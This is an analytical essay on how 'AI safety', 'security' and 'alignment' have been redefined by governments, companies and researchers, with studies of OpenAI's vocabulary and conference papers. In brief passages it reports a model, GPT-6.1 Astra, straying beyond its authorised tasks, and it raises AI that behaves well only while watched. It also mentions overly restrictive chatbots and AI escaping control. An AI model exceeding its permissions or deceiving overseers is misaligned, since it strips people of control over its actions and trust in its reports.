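The department also wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which suggests that it saw them as different things. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The AI Safety Institute acted on the societal aims by appointing Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that it invited grant applications on such topics.

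Kyle's "always" is therefore true only in a weak sense. The institute had worked on weapons and hacking from the beginning, and may have put most of its effort there, but the previous government had also asked it to study bias. A claim about what an institute has always done reports a fact, as a dictionary definition does, so it can be wrong. On the day of his statement, Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change "brings us into line with public expectations", which is hard to explain if the priorities had never changed.

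Still, changing the name was in one way more honest than keeping "Safety" in it while telling the institute to stop studying bias, because the change, like OpenAI's deletion of "safely", gave everyone a reason to ask what had been removed. Say's article and Meyer's both quote critics who asked this.

One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which in 2023 had urged the government to define AI safety broadly. He welcomed action on crime but said he was "deeply concerned" that the renamed institute's new scope excluded any attention to bias. He said the government had committed to tackling such harms through that institute, and that it was unclear who would now do so. He also mentioned AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

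The government replied that other parts of Kyle's department covered bias. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. This answers the charge that nobody in government was working on bias, but it doesn't fully answer Birtwistle, because supporting remedies for bias is different from testing the most advanced models for it. The department itself justified the institute in 2023 by saying that most evaluations of those models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders couldn't verify the results.

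Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, who co-wrote the co-option thesis, worried less about which harms the institute had dropped than about how well it would examine those it kept. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" carried out "under the banner of security" might clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation like that used in safety-critical industries, insulated from partnerships with AI companies. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services at the same time as the new name, so her worry about partnerships had some basis. But her statement was a warning about the future and cited no poor evaluation by the institute.

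Meyer went further than either critic and wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control. In his statement to Parliament, however, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves", and called the institute critical to addressing them. Security usually implies an adversary, and until then most people would have called an out-of-control model a safety problem. The government had thus dropped the broader word, "safety", and then stretched "security" to cover part of its meaning. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, avoids both words in its mission statement and writes of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

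### The American institute and the standing of "safety"

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

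Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in effect accusing others of giving "national security" a persuasive definition. He then promised that commercial AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards", so he evidently still thought the phrase was worth using.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed besides the name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had reason to be relieved that the institute survived.

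The centre's list of duties gives each of them some support. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. A safety engineer would recognise that as safety work. But Lutnick also told it to assess America's position in international competition, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last duty is closer to trade policy. The word "demonstrable" also narrows the centre's scope somewhat, because nobody can easily demonstrate the loss of control over a system that doesn't exist yet.

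"Safety" had lost some of its approving force among the people running the government. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which he described as the title of a conference from a couple of years earlier. Officials also told some of the government's research partners, in unpublished instructions, to drop safety terms from their work. The Center for AI Policy offered one explanation, that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. If so, the phrase's broader meaning had hurt its reputation.

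The phrase "AI safety" probably lost favour more than the word "safety" did. An official who dislikes the phrase is unlikely to object to "air safety". This happened among one set of politicians, and most of the public can still like a term after politicians in government stop liking it.

By 2026 the preferred word in official American documents was "security". A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The body's name would then have "Security" where it once had "Safety". In September the appeals court described the danger from Claude as a "national-security risk", though it took that idea from the statute. "Security" suits a government that wants to test models for weapons and hacking without seeming to regulate them, because voters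 of most political persuasions expect the state to provide security.

### The Paris Call

"Safety" returned to an official title on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has both "safety" and "security" in its English title. The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has only "sécurité", which can cover both, so a French government can leave open which it means, while an English-speaking one has to choose a word or use both. French can still make the distinction, as in the opening sentence, which calls for AI that is "sûre, sécurisée", where the English has "safe, secure".

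In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, to hold everyone involved responsible according to their role, and to share warnings about serious incidents. The dangers it names are misuse, especially for cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. It contains nothing about bias, discrimination or privacy. The word "safety" had returned to the title, but the declaration left out the societal harms that the British government had counted as part of safety in 2023.

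Many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could say it is keeping to its existing practices. On sharing information about incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

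The firmest language concerns safety. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the definition of "safe" depends on the country. In countries with demanding standards, the commitment mostly repeats what the law may already require, and in countries with no standards it requires nothing of companies.

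Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration also has no deadlines or penalties, so the criticism that it is not legally binding is fair. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

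The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies as supporters and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published a day later, has nine governments and nine companies. The additions include Britain, which had refused to sign the previous Paris summit's declaration in the same week that it renamed its institute. LawZero and SaferAI, two organisations that work on AI safety, also appear on the Canadian list, so not everyone in the field shared CeSIA's low opinion of the text.

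They may have valued the promise on shutdowns, which is more definite than the rest. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop their models wherever they control the operation, "including during training and internal use". An outside inspector could check whether a company has such a mechanism and whether it works, but the declaration lets the company decide whether an outside inspection is appropriate.

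## Researchers and advocates: competing definitions of safety and alignment

Critics who accuse companies and governments of redefining "safety" and "alignment" usually offer their own definitions, most of which also depart from earlier use. Less money depends on these definitions than on a Pentagon contract, but they matter because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a research field affect which projects get funding and which experts a government consults.

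### How "alignment" moved from future AI to chatbots

The people who first worried about superintelligent machines called their subject "Friendly AI" or "the control problem". They changed the name partly for its tone, well before any company had an aligned product to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI may kill everyone, thought "control problem" could sound adversarial. He also thought "AI safety" made the goal sound like an extra, when it should be part of the design, just as engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up. "Alignment" suggested pointing a system in the right direction from the start.

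Even then "alignment" had no single meaning. In 2014 the institute called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Yudkowsky also used "AI alignment" for the whole study of how to build advanced AI that produces good outcomes. By 2018 some researchers preferred a narrower sense, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer wants them is aligned in this sense, even if he prefers oranges. People who use Yudkowsky's broad definition have little basis for complaining that the term's meaning has drifted, since nearly everyone who builds AI expects good results and their work would therefore count as alignment.

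Still, most people who used the word had very capable AI in mind. The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, but that "alignment" was now more popular and more specific to that risk. His retrospective essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes this passage and a recent remark by another researcher, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. One conversation is weak evidence, but the thesis does show what "alignment" suggested to someone in the field in 2021.

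In the sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger attributes the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user did best to type a short list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. GPT-3 could already do such tasks, but researchers still had to get it to act on a plain request. Alignment techniques did that and made the model into a product anyone could use. Problems that most AI researchers had dismissed became central to their work "almost overnight".

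Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that the original problem was to get an AI to *want* to do what people want. An AI that wants to do so can still fail because it doesn't know how, and a clever AI that doesn't want to may behave well only while people are checking.

The meaning of "alignment" could have changed without anyone planning it. Some of the researchers who worried about superintelligence also helped to develop the training methods that companies later used, and they kept using the word for that work. A model that followed instructions was much easier to sell, so the newer sense had an advantage whether or not anyone noticed. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that the field is now solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for", but that complaint is about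 the result and offers no evidence of anyone's reasons for using the word.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who favoured the narrower sense, feared that companies would hold up extremely cautious chatbots as successes of alignment, and that people frustrated by those chatbots might then associate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive". In Stevenson's terms, the word "alignment" would first change its content and then lose its approving force. Casper quotes and accepts this worry in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, but he denies that work on existential risk is separate from work on near-term uses.

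Krueger lists several ways the mixed usage misleads people, and points out that they all make the situation look better than it is. A company may call a model aligned when it has merely seen no misbehaviour, although checking a system's goals (he calls this assurance) is a separate and perhaps harder problem. "Aligned" also sounds like a yes-or-no property, but every model misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable. Methods that work on a tool that waits for instructions may not work on an agent that acts without being asked, or on a superintelligence. And a system could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit.

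That is true of the ones he lists, but "align" can also mislead in the other direction. "Nobody knows how to align AI" is a defensible statement about superintelligence. A reader who takes "align" in the newer sense will conclude that today's chatbots ignore what people ask, and campaigners for stricter laws have little reason to correct that mistake.

### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, doubted that "alignment" had a settled meaning. They compared it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed referent that groups fill with their own aims while appearing to agree. Laclau distinguished this from a floating signifier, whose meaning varies with the context. Empty signifiers have more to do with power, because a group that gets its aim accepted as everybody's aim gains authority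 over the others.

The range of definitions they collected supports the comparison. Researchers had written of aligning AI with people's wants, motives, goals, expectations, norms of communication, and stated or idealised preferences. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", so the phrase can unite people who would disagree about almost any particular value. (A commenter on *Don't Call It AI Alignment* did object, on the grounds that human values gave us war and slavery.)

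To train a model for "alignment", though, a developer has to give the word some definite meaning. Somebody has to hire raters, tell them what to look for and turn their answers into data, so choosing which values to use also means choosing whose. Kirk and colleagues ask anyone who builds a dataset to state two choices, though they don't offer a better definition of "alignment" themselves. The first choice is whether raters judge quality in general or specific traits such as honesty. The second is whether the developer defines quality or those traits (a prescriptive approach) or the raters do (a descriptive one).

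| | General quality | Named traits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer defines it | Raters judge how good a summary is, under guidelines so detailed that they prefer the present tense | Raters judge "safety" by objectives that Google derived from its own AI principles |
| Raters define it | Visitors to a website say which of two chatbots gave the better reply | Raters pick the more "helpful" reply and decide for themselves what counts as helpful |

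The second choice determines how a project treats disagreement between raters. If two raters differ over whether a joke is harmful, a prescriptive project treats the difference as an error and tries to reduce it, while a descriptive one records it as a fact about people. Kirk and colleagues found both attitudes on one page of an earlier paper, which called the evaluation of summaries subjective but also described differences between raters as "noise".

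Their scheme would be useful against slogans that shorten "aligned with the airline" to "aligned", because the airline would have to state that it had written the definition itself. It couldn't make the airline care about passengers. The scheme also isn't neutral between the older and newer senses of the word. It treats alignment as something that raters' judgments can capture, and existential risk appears only at the end of a footnote on what various people take the word to mean. The table has no place for the problem of a system clever enough to deceive its raters.

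"Empty" is also too strong for some uses, such as the alignment tests that kept OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

### Who widened "AI safety"

In March 2024 several people complained that others had stretched "AI safety" too far. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers, most of whom he thought scorned extinction risk, were broadening every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to end those efforts. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the broadening a "purposeful confusion of terms" that helped people preoccupied with diversity.

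Both men alleged strategic redefinition, but their only evidence of intent was who stood to gain. Krueger, by contrast, believes his own side adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern with existential risk respectable, by letting the phrase also cover problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote before he founded Anthropic. Krueger recalls that diluting the phrase had "seemed strategically useful".

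This is one participant's interpretation, and it concerns the adoption of a phrase that Yampolskiy had coined in 2010. But Krueger's claim is awkward for his own community, which makes it more credible than a guess about opponents. If he is right, people worried about extinction deliberately broadened the phrase nearly a decade before Yudkowsky suspected others of doing so.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety "always included a broad definition of safety", beginning with academic researchers and the "trust and safety" teams at technology companies. In her account, the British government's institute then tried to narrow the term to technical issues in future advanced systems.

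Both parts of this claim are doubtful. Trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on online platforms, belong to a field with a similar name but a separate history. Albergotti reports that until recently people who worked on bias and surveillance saw their fields as entirely separate from "AI safety". The British institute's founding documents listed bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the things it would evaluate. Nelson's use of "always" resembles Kyle's claim a year later, made for the opposite purpose, that the institute's priorities had been about security all along.

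### The case for a wide definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever its history. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software and rogue superintelligence, but excludes work with other aims, such as securing justice for people AI has already harmed or determining who may legitimately hold power over AI.

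They reject two narrower conceptions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms, mainly from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering, which excludes proposals to license the largest models and philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

They argue that a good concept should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help to reduce harm. On the first point, most technical research in AI safety uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because it learned from text containing both. A definition that put these problems in different fields would obscure their common cause.

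Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects, and chooses which experts advise governments, solely by how much each could reduce harm. The other two use the same standard, but one considers only catastrophic harms and the other only engineering methods, so both will sometimes pass over the most useful project. A narrow definition also encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current chatbot, and only the team that connected its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules.

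They expect the objection that catastrophic risks would get less attention, and answer that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on catastrophic risks would still come first if it reduced more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

The best reply is that the first community does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by merit, and a definition can't make real funders do that. Suppose one project will certainly prevent 50 wrongful loan refusals, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a million deaths. The second prevents 100 deaths on average, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 it will prevent none. A funder who has to report results every year will be tempted by the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also remark that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. Work on existing systems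 may well attract more money than it deserves in a single broad field, and a separate field with its own budget is one way to prevent that. Rare diseases have their own charities for a similar reason.

Their definition also depends on what a project aims to do, and aims are easy to claim. Research on stopping a chatbot from telling rude jokes would count as AI safety no matter how little harm it prevented, so the definition offers little protection against safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli, who traced the concept creep of "safety", avoid these problems by declining to defend a definition of their own.

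### Lowering the word, or dividing it differently

Critics concerned with bias and exploitation can also keep the narrow meaning of "AI safety" and attack the term's reputation. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, takes the term to mean roughly that nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. By that definition, a hiring program that rejects a woman because of her sex and gives no reason can pass as safe, because she can't see what went wrong. He concludes that the label may give harmful AI a "veneer of safety". This is close to Stevenson's quasi-definition, since Deepak P. keeps the term's content fixed and tries to lower people's opinion of it.

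But he supplied much of that content himself. He concedes that official documents on AI safety mention unaccountable power, privacy and human rights, but replies that the practical proposals do hardly anything about them. This reply is stronger than his definition because anyone can check it against what the institutes later did. He has little evidence that talk of AI safety had already weakened European law. He relies mostly on one press release about the EU's AI Act, but that release promised AI that "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy", so it mentioned the rights he feared would be neglected.

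Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort harms by intention rather than size. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. They think broader usage, such as when the *International AI Safety Report* includes "nefarious" uses under safety, makes it harder to match remedies to risks. Whether an ordinary case counts as a safety problem depends on the definition.

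| Case | Any harm from AI | Catastrophes only | Unintended harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software favours men | Safety | Not safety | Safety |
| A thief hacks into one driverless car | Safety | Not safety | Security |
| A very capable system escapes human control | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A terrorist asks a chatbot for a weapon design and gets it | Safety | Safety | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because Lin and colleagues define security as resistance to attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and the terrorist has only asked the system a question. Yet he intended the harm, so the case doesn't fit comfortably under safety either. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap, but this is one of the dangers governments worry about most, and a scheme meant to settle boundaries should classify it.

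### Whether a wide definition makes the word partisan

Some people want "AI safety" to stay narrow for political reasons. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that the wide definition grouped divisive subjects, such as content moderation, with goals that nearly everyone supports, such as preventing biological weapons. The worry was that conservatives might then equate "AI safety" with "woke AI". Albergotti agreed, and asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

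Some supporters of work on extinction risk also argue that the shifting meaning of "safety" misleads the coalition behind it. People join to prevent a catastrophe and later find themselves defending a chatbot that won't discuss a politician. Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract word to a box with a false bottom, because a speaker can change the contents without anyone seeing.

The prediction has partly come true. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", and have used the connection to also dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction. He adds that this was easier because early safety work on language models did focus on racial and gender bias, although later studies found the models biased against conservatives.

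Even with a narrow definition, however, people might have mocked the word, because many find the fear of extinction ridiculous. The argument gives campaigners a reason to be careful about which causes they combine, but biased loan decisions are still harmful when a government stops wanting to hear about them. A definition chosen to suit the current government may also need changing after the next election.

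### Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, would rather drop "AI safety" and talk about "responsible AI". He explained why in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), a letter he published the week of Vance's speech in Paris.

Ng bases his argument on a comparison between aeroplanes and laptops. An aeroplane can be unsafe in itself, because a badly built one may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng thinks a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe, and only what people do with it can be harmful. He considers AI a general-purpose technology like the laptop, so he argues that people should stop asking whether AI is safe and discourage harmful applications of it, such as fake pornographic images of real people.

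The comparison is the weak part of Ng's argument. Faulty laptop batteries have caught fire through no fault of their owners. More importantly, some AI systems fail the test Ng applies to aeroplanes. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, and users can't remove a fault like that from the model by being careful. Ng was writing before that report, and his comparison suits a translation program much better than an agent with access to a company's computers.

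Safety engineers would partly agree with him. Habli and Dobbe both hold that safety depends on how and where people use a system. But they conclude that someone must examine each use in its setting, and Habli complains that developers of general-purpose systems often avoid stating what the uses are.

The change of words also affects who has to act. Ng assigns responsibility to the people who build and use applications. He doesn't deny that the companies that make the underlying models have duties, but it is hard to see what those duties would be if only applications can be unsafe. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on a model that sometimes invents drug doses. The model's developer could correct the fault once. Otherwise each company has to discover it and work around it, and some won't.

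Ng is open about what he wants the new term to achieve. He writes that "language shapes thought", that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, and that talking about responsible AI will bring the technology's benefits sooner. Near the end he has to write "responsible [use of] AI", because "responsible AI" could equally refer to how the companies that make the models behave. Eleven months later Hegseth put the same phrase at the head of an order against suppliers' limits on use, though such limits are one way for a supplier to discourage harmful applications.

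### New names

Others have tried to avoid the disputed words by inventing new ones. Krueger and the researcher Andrew Critch put "existential safety" in the title of a 2020 paper. In an interview about the paper for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, Critch said more precise terms were needed. He thought "AI safety" without a qualifier misled people on both sides. Someone who came to hear about driverless cars might end up in a discussion of extinction, or vice versa.

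But "existential" already had a meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised "existential risk", also applies it to disasters that humanity would survive, if they are as grave as extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) describes how Critch preferred to restrict the term to extinction. By January 2021 he had also published a definition that included other outcomes of comparable moral importance, so within about half a year the term meant to end the confusion had two meanings.

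"Existential safety" caught on among some specialists. Krueger recalls that when he joined the British government's institute as a research director, his fellow director Yarin Gal described his own field as AI safety, without the word "existential". The term had succeeded in marking a difference that "AI safety" had hidden, but for the same reason, researchers who want a respectable general label are unlikely to adopt it. Krueger now writes "AI x-safety" for short, and reports that many people have gone back to calling the same thing "AI safety".

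Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" goes further. The term is so ugly that companies are unlikely to put it on their product pages, as they have done with "alignment". It had some uptake, and in March 2023 MIRI (2023) carried a post about "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problems, though the writer evidently thought readers might need the old word too. Few people outside the movement use the new term. Critics have complained that it left the movement without a name its members would accept, so outsiders kept calling them "doomers". It is also inaccurate for people who fear that AI will take control without killing everyone.

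Another proposal splits "alignment" into "aimability", which means getting a system to do what its maker intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which means choosing good goals for it. The terms make the distinction clear, but calling a chatbot "aimable" sounds much less reassuring than calling it "aligned", and neither term has displaced "alignment".

### How the proposals do on the four questions

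The first three questions for judging a redefinition are whether the speaker has announced the change, argued for it, and kept a name for the old sense.

| Proposal | Announced? | Argued for? | Does the old sense keep a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alignment" as getting models to follow instructions | Mostly not, since usage shifted gradually | Seldom | Partly, in phrases such as "existential safety" |
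| "Safety" as reducing any harm from AI | Yes | Yes, at length | "Catastrophic risk" remains, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate field for it under any name |
| "Safety" as preventing catastrophe | Often not | Yes, by Yudkowsky and others | Bias has "AI ethics", but smaller accidents have no obvious name |
| "Safety" as avoiding unintended harm | Yes | Yes | Attacks go to "security", and ordinary misuse has no clear place |
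| "Responsible AI" in place of "AI safety" | Yes | Yes, by a weak comparison | No, because danger from the model itself has no name |
| "Existential safety" | Yes | Yes | Yes, because "safety" can keep its wider sense |

New terms do best because they don't redefine words that other people already use, but they also gain the least approval. Academic authors do well on the first two questions partly because academic work requires them to define terms and give reasons. Those definitions and reasons don't help people who know only the title of a paper or the name of an institute.

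Few of the proposals address the remaining question of whether speakers honour commitments made under the old sense. Suppose that in 2016 a donor gave a laboratory $1 million for "alignment research", which both understood to mean research on the goals of superintelligent machines. If the laboratory later spends the money on making a chatbot follow instructions, it can't defend itself by pointing out that everyone now calls this alignment.

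The same reasoning limits what Harding and Kirk-Giannini can ask for. They want funders of AI safety to be open to research that doesn't mention catastrophic risk. New funders can agree, but an organisation that raised money to prevent extinction would first need its donors' consent. Advocates of a narrow definition face a similar obligation to the public. The British government promised in 2023 that its safety institute would examine bias as well as loss of control. People who relied on that promise kept their claim even after Yudkowsky or anyone else decided the two subjects needed different names.

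## Word counts and benchmark studies

A policy or a memorandum shows how one organisation used a word on one occasion. Researchers have looked for wider changes in usage by counting words in ten years of OpenAI's articles, sorting tens of thousands of research papers by subject, and checking what well-known safety tests measure. These methods are good at showing the size and timing of a change, but much worse at showing why it happened.

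### Ten years of OpenAI's articles

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted related forms, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", as one term and totalled each term's uses by year.

| Year | "safe" | "risk" | "alignment" | "responsible" | "ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
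| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 50 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 28 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 37 | 3 |

Uses of "safe" rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2024. They peaked in the year covered by the OpenAI tax return that omitted "safely" from the company's mission statement, so the deletion did not indicate that the company was giving up the word.

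These are raw totals. Wilfley and colleagues don't report how many articles OpenAI posted each year, so the table can't show how often a typical article mentioned safety. If OpenAI posted five times as many articles in 2024 as in 2022, the word appeared only about twice as often in the average 2024 article as in the average 2022 one.

Extra articles should raise the counts of all the terms, so comparing the terms with one another partly corrects for them. Use of "risk" rose almost ninefold over the same two years, nearly as much as "safe", while use of "alignment" fell by almost a third. OpenAI used "alignment" 89 times for every 100 uses of "safe" in 2022, but only 6 times in 2024. More articles can't explain that change, so the company's public vocabulary probably shifted from alignment toward safety and risk.

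OpenAI first filed its 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment", and later under "Safety" alone. Wilfley and colleagues, who found the earlier label in the Internet Archive, read the change as a signal of how OpenAI wants people to see its work. But a web editor merging two categories would have produced the same change, and one example can't show which explanation is right.

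The figures in the "ethics" column add up to 16, but there must have been at least 21 uses. Sixteen articles used the word or a variant such as "ethical", and five of them used it two or three times. The column may count articles, while the others count uses, or it may leave out some variants. Correcting it would hardly matter, because even the maximum of 26 uses is very few for ten years. In one article, the word appeared only in a new compliance officer's former job title.

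Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there is significant "ethics-washing", in which ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a constraint. Their word counts don't support this conclusion well, since a company can't gain much reputation from a word it hardly uses. If OpenAI was using a word to win approval, "safety" is the better candidate, in which case it matters what the company meant by "safety".

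Word counts don show how a word is used. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, but mostly in the reinforcement learning sense of a rule by which a program chooses its actions. By 2024 the count had risen back to 122, and many of those uses concerned governance. Some of the uses of "safety" in 2019 came from the name of Safety Gym, a set of training environments. Word counts also don't distinguish "we delayed the model because it wasn't safe" from "our safest model yet is out today".

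The words next to "safety" are more informative. In its early years OpenAI wrote of a "concrete safety problem". Phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident" appeared between 2020 and 2022, and by mid-2025 the typical ones were "safety check" and "safety testing". The word had moved from a research topic toward procedures. This shift would be expected if "safe" were coming to mean "passed the tests", as in the release argument. But a company that had gained many customers would also talk more about checks, even if it still meant the same thing by "safe".

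Close reading can examine content directly. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents on safety from three chatbot companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. The companies also presented risk as requiring constant monitoring and gradual release. But De and colleagues begin from a conception of safety that includes equitable access, transparency and accountability, so they would see a company that used the engineers' definition as having left something out. They also study how companies present safety, not how that presentation has changed, so their reading can't distinguish strategy from drift.

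### What safety researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

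The subjects of safety papers changed too. Between 2020 and 2025, the share that tried to explain how models work fell from 56% to 33%, while the share that dealt with attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva adds that agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents would behave, "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% to 0.6%. But the number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from 6 to about 8. Their share fell because the total number of safety papers grew much faster. Work on understanding models likewise grew from 19 papers to more than 400 while its share fell.

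This pattern is consistent with selection that nobody designed, but the figures track papers rather than researchers, so they can't show whether people who published in 2020 are still doing the same sort of work.

Silva's percentages depend on a narrow definition of safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Under this definition, work on discrimination counts as ethics, and work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers counts as reliability. Silva took the definition from AI companies' frameworks to show what it leaves out, and applied it to all six years. The percentages therefore track a subject as people define it now, not how many researchers in 2020 called their own work "safety".

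Silva's main complaint is that safety research ignores harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. Silva concedes that some such findings follow partly from the definition, and so also examined all 254 papers that focused on race, however they were classified. Of these, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. The share of safety papers that mentioned any harm to people or social groups was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25.

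That fits poorly with the concept-creep account. Fearnley and Habli found that "safety" had spread to systemic injustice in government documents and policy reports, but it seems hardly to have spread at the conferences where technical researchers publish. Published research had also moved toward catastrophe less than the public debate might suggest. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about the control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

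*AI Safety for Everyone*, by contrast, infers that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them from a database search finished in November 2023, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on corrupted images or wrongly labelled data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk.

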